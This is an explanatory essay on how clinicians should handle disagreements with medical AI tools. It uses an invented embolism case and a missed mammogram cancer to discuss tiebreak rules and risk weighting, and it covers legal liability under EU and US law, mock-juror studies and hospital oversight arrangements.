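Pozzi and colleagues test all three approaches on an invented case. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has had bleeding in the gut. A scan shows a small clot in one of the smaller arteries of the lung.

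Untreated pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30% of patients, but clots as small as this patient's may not always need treatment, especially in patients who bleed easily. The evidence is mixed, and guidelines leave the choice to the physician. PE-TER, a fictional AI system whose treatment advice has been about as good as clinicians' in over five years of use, recommends a full dose of anticoagulants (blood thinners). Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, recommends close monitoring without drugs. The patient is stable and afraid of bleeding after bad experiences with anticoagulants.

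If Dr Parker defers to PE-TER, the patient gets the full dose, although its advice does not account for that fear. In the story, PE-TER bases its advice on stable, otherwise healthy patients who did best on the full dose. That seems the wrong comparison for someone with kidney disease and a history of bleeding, so Dr Parker has a factual reason to discount the advice. But the recommendation could still have prompted her to consider a short course of anticoagulants, an option she may miss if she simply overrules PE-TER.

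Strictly, the rule of disagreement doesn't apply, because Dr Parker and PE-TER agree on the diagnosis and disagree only about treatment. Pozzi and colleagues extend the rule to treatment and then raise two objections. One is that treatment must be prompt, so waiting for another physician could harm the patient. This objection is serious in many emergencies but less so here, because the patient is stable, the clot is small, and Dr Parker already proposes to wait and watch. A brief phone call would probably add little risk.

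The other objection is that the second physician might propose a third treatment. Thrombolysis, which dissolves clots with stronger drugs, would be an odd choice for so small a clot in a patient who has bled before, but a short course of anticoagulants is plausible. There would then be no majority, but the three options differ mainly in how much anticoagulant the patient gets. If we count PE-TER as a voter and assume that each voter prefers options closer to their own, the short course would beat either alternative by two votes to one. A third opinion can therefore help to settle a treatment dispute, provided that the voters agree on which risks are worth taking.

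### Four assumptions about disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues reject four assumptions that they find in all three approaches:

- Clinicians should always resolve a disagreement with AI.
- Whoever has more authority on the facts should resolve it.
- Agreement between clinician and AI is unproblematic.
- A disagreement makes the clinician and the AI opponents.

Their point about agreement repeats Jongsma and Sand's objection. They add the term "false confirmation", from Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025), for cases in which a clinician and an AI agree on a wrong answer. This agreement can make the clinician more confident in the answer.

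Even when a disagreement remains unresolved, the patient either gets the drug or doesn't. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that a physician can sometimes suspend treatment until the diagnosis is clearer, but here that would amount to siding with Dr Parker. She could, however, choose to monitor the patient without concluding that PE-TER was wrong, and decide in advance which changes in the patient's condition would make her start treatment.

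Under the philosopher Keren's strict definition of authority, an authority's word is a reason to disregard one's other evidence. An AI's output rarely deserves that status. But a physician can defer to an AI without treating it as an authority, because its answer still seems the most likely after the physician has weighed all the other evidence.

Pozzi and colleagues deliberately offer no standard procedure for handling a disagreement. They advise finding out whether it comes from different evidence, the weight given to that evidence, different views of acceptable risk or different values. The physician might then repeat a test, gather more evidence, adjust the dose or refer the patient to another specialist. Dr Parker might choose the short course, which gives PE-TER's advice some weight without following it completely.

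This advice is sensible for a physician with time to think, but it leaves much to discretion, which people have often used badly when deciding whether to accept AI advice. If the AI is opaque, the physician may also be unable to find the source of the disagreement. A hospital could test the rule of disagreement by comparing results with and without it, but it would be hard to tell whether a physician had followed this advice. The paper appeared as a target article in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, and no replies seem to have been published yet.

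### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

Pozzi and colleagues point out that Dr Parker and PE-TER may both be cautious, one about bleeding and the other about clots. The table uses invented risks to show how this could lead to different recommendations even if they agreed on every fact. The last three columns add the two risks, counting a serious clot as equal to one, three or five serious bleeds.

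| Option | Risk of serious clot | Risk of serious bleed | Harm if a clot equals 1 bleed | Harm if a clot equals 3 bleeds | Harm if a clot equals 5 bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 3% | 1% | **4** | 10 | 16 |
| Short course | 1.5% | 3% | 4.5 | **7.5** | 10.5 |
| Full dose | 1% | 5% | 6 | 8 | **10** |

Each option is best under one of the three weightings. The short course is best only if a clot is between about 1.3 and 4 times as bad as a bleed. Neither another look at the scan nor a vote among physicians could reveal the right weighting for this patient, as with treatment for low-risk DCIS.

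Now suppose that everyone counts a clot as equal to five bleeds but Dr Parker thinks this patient's history doubles the risk of bleeding on anticoagulants. If she is right, the harm rises to 13.5 for the short course and 15 for the full dose, while monitoring stays at 16. The short course then replaces the full dose as the best option. This is a factual disagreement, and pooling can help with it. A specialist in blood disorders could give another estimate, and records of similar patients could show how often they bled.

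PE-TER's recommendation combines both kinds of judgement, because it depends on estimated risks and on what counted as the best outcome for earlier patients, which implies some weighting of clots against bleeds. If the AI gave a risk estimate for each option instead of a single recommendation, the physicians could check the estimates and the patient could help decide how to weigh the risks.

### The patient's part

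Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, ask whether patients should be told when a physician and an AI disagree, and how patients' preferences should count. They describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The physician suspects the gut and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the AI flags a high probability of a cardiac event and advises admission. More tests could help to show whether the heart is in danger, which does not depend on the patient's preferences, but those preferences matter in deciding whether a small remaining risk is worth a hospital stay.

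In the embolism case, the patient's fear of bleeding suggests that they would give bleeding a lot of weight, and the earlier experiences behind the fear may also be evidence that they are more likely to bleed. Dr Parker should ask about those experiences before treating the fear purely as a preference. If the patient is too ill to answer, a relative may know more about the patient's preferences and history than a second physician would.

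Pozzi and Jongsma note that agreement among experts probably increases patients' trust, so telling a patient about a disagreement could reduce it. If the AI misread a scan and someone corrected the error, there is little reason to tell the patient. But when the disagreement is about acceptable risk, the patient needs to know both options to choose between them.

Patients also differ on whether an AI can give a second opinion. In *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, an interview study, some participants thought it could and others strongly disagreed. One compared the AI's output to a reading from a heart monitor and said that a second opinion had to come from another person who looked at the data. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, a patient who asks for a second opinion needs no further physician if the AI confirms the diagnosis. That participant would reasonably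 feel that they had not received a second opinion.

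## Who answers for a joint decision in law and in the hospital

Kempt and Nagel's case for a second physician depends on the claim that nobody can hold an AI responsible. Courts and hospitals therefore have to decide which of the several people involved in a joint decision are responsible.

### One missed cancer under three arrangements

Suppose the faint specks on the 56-year-old woman's mammogram are an early cancer. This time the AI gives them a low score and radiologist A again thinks they are harmless, though radiologist B would have recalled the woman. She receives a normal result and finds a lump 18 months later.

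She may want to know why nobody recalled her, whether somebody did their job badly, and who will compensate her. The answers can involve different people. In England, A could explain the reading, and a review could find that A met the usual standard. If it found negligence, the NHS would pay the compensation, not A. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) also separates legal liability from professional accountability, the hospital's own governance and the regulator's oversight. Agyei calls it an "accountability vacuum" when nobody has clearly allocated these duties for a clinical AI or nobody carries them out.

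| | AI as advisor | Separate readings with a tiebreak | AI clears alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | Saw the low score and cleared her | Cleared her without seeing the score | Never saw the case |
| Radiologist B | Never saw the case | Never saw the case, because A and the AI agreed | Never saw the case |
| Hospital | Chose the AI and how to display its answer | Chose the AI and the rule that agreement is final | Chose the AI and its threshold, and decided that nobody would check |
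| Developer | Built the AI that missed the cancer | Built the AI that missed the cancer | Built the AI that missed the cancer |

When the AI is an advisor, A is the obvious person to ask about the miss, though A may not know how much the low score affected the decision. The miss isn't necessarily A's fault. In the English review of interval cancers, only 7 in 100 had signs on the earlier mammogram that most readers would have detected.

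With separate readings, A answers only for A's own reading, and B has nothing to explain. The woman's best complaint is about the rule, because in ordinary double reading B would have seen the mammogram and flagged it. The hospital can reply that its rule finds at least as many cancers overall. Both may be right, since a rule that is better for women as a group can still harm one of them. The hospital's blame depends on whether it was reasonable to adopt the rule, and A probably had no part in that decision. If the AI had flagged the specks and B had sided with A, B would be in a much worse position, because the record would show that B cleared a cancer the AI had found.

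If the AI cleared the mammogram alone, no clinician can explain the reading. The hospital can explain how it tested the AI and chose the threshold. The developer may argue that the system worked as described, because an AI with an advertised sensitivity of 80% is expected to miss one cancer in five.

### Rules that fix the number of readers

A hospital may not be free to choose among these arrangements. The English programme requires double reading, so a service there could replace the second reader only in an approved trial such as EDITH, unless the guidance changed. In Germany, the cancer screening directive of the Federal Joint Committee, which decides what statutory health insurance covers, requires two doctors to read each mammogram independently. A consensus conference then considers suspicious findings. PRAIM kept both radiologists. It also estimated what would happen if nobody read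 the "normal" scans, but the German rules don't allow this.

The European Commission's breast cancer guidelines also favour double reading, with consensus or arbitration for disagreements, but they are not binding on countries. American federal rules require at least one qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. All of these rules are written for at least one human reader, so they would have to change in each place before AI could clear mammograms alone.

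The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of decision and puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include most AI that interprets medical images. One of these is human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, although awareness doesn't remove the bias.

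Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves the number of people who must oversee medical AI, such as a system that reads mammograms, to other rules. It sets a number only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

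It is less clear whether Article 14 would allow AI to clear scans alone. Oversight has to suit the system's risks and autonomy, so a team that monitors results and can switch the AI off might be enough. But overseers must also be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation", which they cannot do if they never see the result. EU data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person.

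Hospitals have their own duty under Article 26 of the EU AI Act to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide on a private website, says authority is the most often missing of the three. An overseer does not really have authority if a manager reviews every override as an exception.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

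The date for medical devices could still lose much of its importance. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these devices to a different part of the Act. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that AI devices would then remain under the Act but be exempt from its high-risk requirements, unless the Commission later reinstated some of them. The EU's Council and Parliament rejected the proposal when they agreed on the Omnibus in May 2026 (Gleiss Lutz, *Healthcare and Life Sciences*). But Taylor Wessing expects the question to return when the medical device rules are revised (*Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*).

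### Malpractice and product liability

Rules about readers and oversight don't settle who pays for a missed cancer. In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. A doctor breaches that duty by failing to act as a reasonably careful practitioner would have in the same circumstances.

German law applies much the same standard, but different people decide whether it has been met. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain that lay juries in the United States usually choose between experts hired by each side, while German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

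Malpractice law works best when a doctor made the decision. If the AI only advised the doctor, the court can ask whether the doctor read the mammogram carefully. If the AI cleared the mammogram alone, the patient would have to sue the hospital over its choice of system or the developer over the system itself. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, adds that it is hard to prove what caused an error when nobody can explain the AI's output.

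Leaving the final decision to a doctor can protect an AI tool's developer as well as the patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. But the article also quotes Martin Hilbert, a digital information researcher at the University of California, Davis, who sees courts around the country holding AI companies responsible for what their systems do.

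The EU is making it easier to sue developers. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

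The Directive also prevents developers from using a contract to exclude their liability to the injured person. A radiologist's failure to notice the AI's error would not reduce what the developer owes the patient, though the developer might try to recover some of the money from the hospital.

The woman with the missed cancer could still lose, because a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and they are not entitled to expect an AI to find every cancer. Her case would be stronger if the AI missed far more cancers than its developer had claimed, or regularly missed specks that ordinary readers find. It would be more complicated if the hospital had raised the AI's threshold to reduce false alarms, because that change may have caused the miss.

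A system on the market before the December date remains under the older rules. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, reports that courts in England and Wales have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Someone harmed there by stand-alone AI would generally have to prove negligence, although the Law Commission plans to review the law.

### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

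Most malpractice claims settle out of court, so few verdicts show how juries treat AI. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first experiment, which appeared in *NEJM AI*. In it, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. Each participant decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

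The second experiment appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, describes 282 participants who read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleed worse and caused permanent brain damage. Half of the participants, chosen at random, were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others were told that the radiologist had read it twice, once before and once after seeing the result. The researchers call this a "double read", although the term usually means that two radiologists read the scan.

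| Experiment | What participants learned about the missed bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No AI | 56% |
| 2025 | AI missed it too | 50% |
| 2025 | AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34% |
| 2025 | AI found it | 73% |
| 2026 | AI found it, and the radiologist read once, after seeing the result | 75% (106 of 142) |
| 2026 | AI found it, and the radiologist read before and after seeing the result | 53% (74 of 140) |

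People judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI had found the bleed, although the radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The difference was similar for the missed cancer, where 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found it and 64% when it had not. Having the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result reduced the share siding with the patient by about 22 points (95% interval roughly 11 to 33), to about the level without AI.

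The second experiment can't show why this helped, because the radiologist who read twice had both formed an opinion without the AI and looked at the scan more often. The participants answered alone and online, without hearing lawyers or experts or discussing the case with other jurors. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) also notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI had missed the problem too.

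The effect of the error rate is a little troubling because the 1% is a false omission rate, the share of cleared scans that are abnormal, which depends heavily on how common the disease is. With the English screening figures, a machine that cleared every woman would find no cancers, yet its false omission rate would be only 1.2%, which might impress a jury.

### The incentive to act on the AI's alarms

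In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, explains what they mean in practice: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects this to lead to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

If the arbitrators in Warren's London study had protected themselves from lawsuits by recalling every woman the AI flagged, they would have avoided 93 possible claims but sent 2,307 healthy women for more tests.

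However, the experiments show pressure to act on the AI's alarms, not to agree with it in general. Participants were only slightly more lenient towards a radiologist who missed a bleed when the AI had also missed it than when there was no AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. A radiologist who sees a bleed that the AI has missed also risks little by reporting it. Acting on the AI's alarms more often would catch some extra disease but also produce more false alarms.

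People seem to judge disagreement with AI less harshly in treatment decisions. Tacconelli and colleagues gave 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians one of four versions of a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. In each version, an AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and she came to harm. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

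| AI's recommendation | Doctor's response | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

Rejecting advice to give standard care lowered the rating in all three groups. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, whether the doctor accepted or rejected it made little difference to the rating. The American results match those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and are evidence against the fear that malpractice law will stop doctors from following unusual but good advice.

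All the averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so even the worst-rated doctor seemed fairly reasonable to most people. The results may differ from those for the missed bleed because a dose is a matter of judgement, whereas an AI that found a bleed was plainly right. The physicians were all unpaid volunteers from four German university hospitals, so they may not judge as court-appointed experts would.

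### The clinician as a safeguard for the developer

A radiologist can thus face blame for overruling an AI that was right or for following one that was wrong. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst when an AI flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's answer could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while rejecting it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking a legal claim if the AI turns out to be right.

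Critics argue that putting a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. American, European and international health bodies recommend that clinicians review AI output, but busy clinicians can't reliably find errors in systems whose workings they can't see. Abulibdeh and colleagues make a similar criticism in a *Lancet* article. According to HIFA's summary, *The Lancet* (2026), time pressure, automation bias and institutional limits often reduce review to cursory approval. Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors, warns in Phillips's article that doctors could become a "liability sink" for systems they barely control. The burden is heaviest in the hospitals Nicholson Price describes, which rely on clinicians because they lack the staff to test AI systems.

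There is also an economic argument for putting more of the cost on developers. If an AI used in 100 hospitals regularly misses one kind of cancer, its developer can fix the fault once for all of them, while clinicians would have to catch the missed cancer in every patient. A developer that pays nothing for such misses has less reason to look for them.

Even if the AI is more accurate, the patient needs a responsible clinician who knows the case, can explain it and can act if something goes wrong. Having to answer for the result also gives the clinician a reason to look carefully, and complete legal protection would weaken that reason.

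In a survey reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians said they should have final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. Clinicians agree less about who should be legally responsible when AI causes harm. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for an AI's harmful result, and another 41% preferred to share responsibility with the manufacturer. A doctor quoted in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British interview study, accepted signing the orders but asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers?"

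The American Medical Association (AMA) wants physicians to have legal protection and to keep a role in overseeing AI. In November 2026, according to Bettelheim, it called for laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product used as intended injures a patient. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors by AI products that they require doctors to use. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations.

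These demands are compatible if the shield covers only errors that a careful physician could not have caught, such as a recommendation based on laboratory results that the AI never received. A broader shield would let doctors keep the final say while others were held liable for their mistakes. It seems fairer to hold each party responsible for what it could see and change. A would then answer for A's reading, the hospital for the rule and the threshold, and the developer for faults in the system and misleading claims about it.

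### Choices for the hospital

A hospital can settle much of this before anyone is harmed by naming who makes the final decision in each type of case and, separately, who is responsible for the AI's threshold and for the rule that combines the judgements. The last two roles are especially important when the AI clears cases alone, because there is no reader to question about the decision. Naming people achieves little unless they have authority over what they are responsible for.

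The contract with the developer should match this division. An indemnification clause can make the hospital cover the developer's losses, regardless of the hospital's own policy on shared responsibility. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October 2026 framework specifically targets such clauses.

Recording each judgement separately helps to explain a decision afterwards. For the woman with the specks, a useful record would contain A's answer before seeing the AI's result, the AI's score, version and threshold, and the reason for any change of mind. Such records can also help a patient's lawyer, and *Radiologist burnout* mentions permanently stored AI findings as a source of stress for radiologists. But without a record of the first answer, A can't prove having read the scan independently. Such a reading seems to have helped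 the radiologist in Bernstein's second experiment.

Bernstein accepts in an interview with AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer. One radiologist who fully interprets 1,000 scans twice does 2,000 readings. Two radiologists who each read every scan once would do the same number and also provide a second opinion. A faster method is for one radiologist to record an answer for every scan and look again only when the AI disagrees. At the first centre in Warren's study, that would mean another look at about 9% of mammograms. If a case where the radiologist and the AI disagreed reached court, its record would look the same as if the radiologist had read every scan twice.

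A tiebreak rule has to specify what counts as a disagreement, who settles it and whether that person sees the earlier answers. It also needs a default for when nobody is available. In Bernstein's stroke case, the drug could be disastrous if the AI was right about the bleed, but if the radiologist was right, the patient could lose brain tissue during the wait. The hospital should decide in advance how long to wait for a second radiologist and what to do if none answers, so that a doctor doesn't have to make up a policy at night.

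Clinicians also need time to use whatever authority they have. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an argument by van de Sande and colleagues that real oversight requires four things: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. A hospital can check the time requirement against its own schedule. A reader expected to read 50 mammograms an hour has 72 seconds for each, including the time to look at the AI's marks and record a reason for rejecting them.

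Hospitals need to audit the cases where a clinician and an AI agree, as well as the disagreements, which most would audit anyway because they are easy to find. Otherwise nobody checks the errors that the two share. In screening, a random sample of agreements is an inefficient way to find these errors. At the English rate of about 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, 10,000 cleared mammograms would include about 30, and only about two of those would have had signs that most readers would detect. It is better to start with the interval cancers as they appear and look up who cleared each woman. English services already review these cancers, so they would only need to add the AI's answer to the file and count how often it had agreed with the reader.

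Someone also needs the authority to change the number of readers. If the AI starts missing cancers or flags twice as many women as expected, that person should be able to bring back a second reader without waiting for a new contract or a committee's approval. In England and Germany, a service may add readers but can't use fewer than the national rules require.

Using this authority depends on having enough staff. Suppose a service screens 50,000 women a year and replaces its second reader with AI. Withdrawing the AI would require another 50,000 human readings a year, the work of ten readers at the English minimum of 5,000 each. A service that had let those readers go could not return to double reading quickly.
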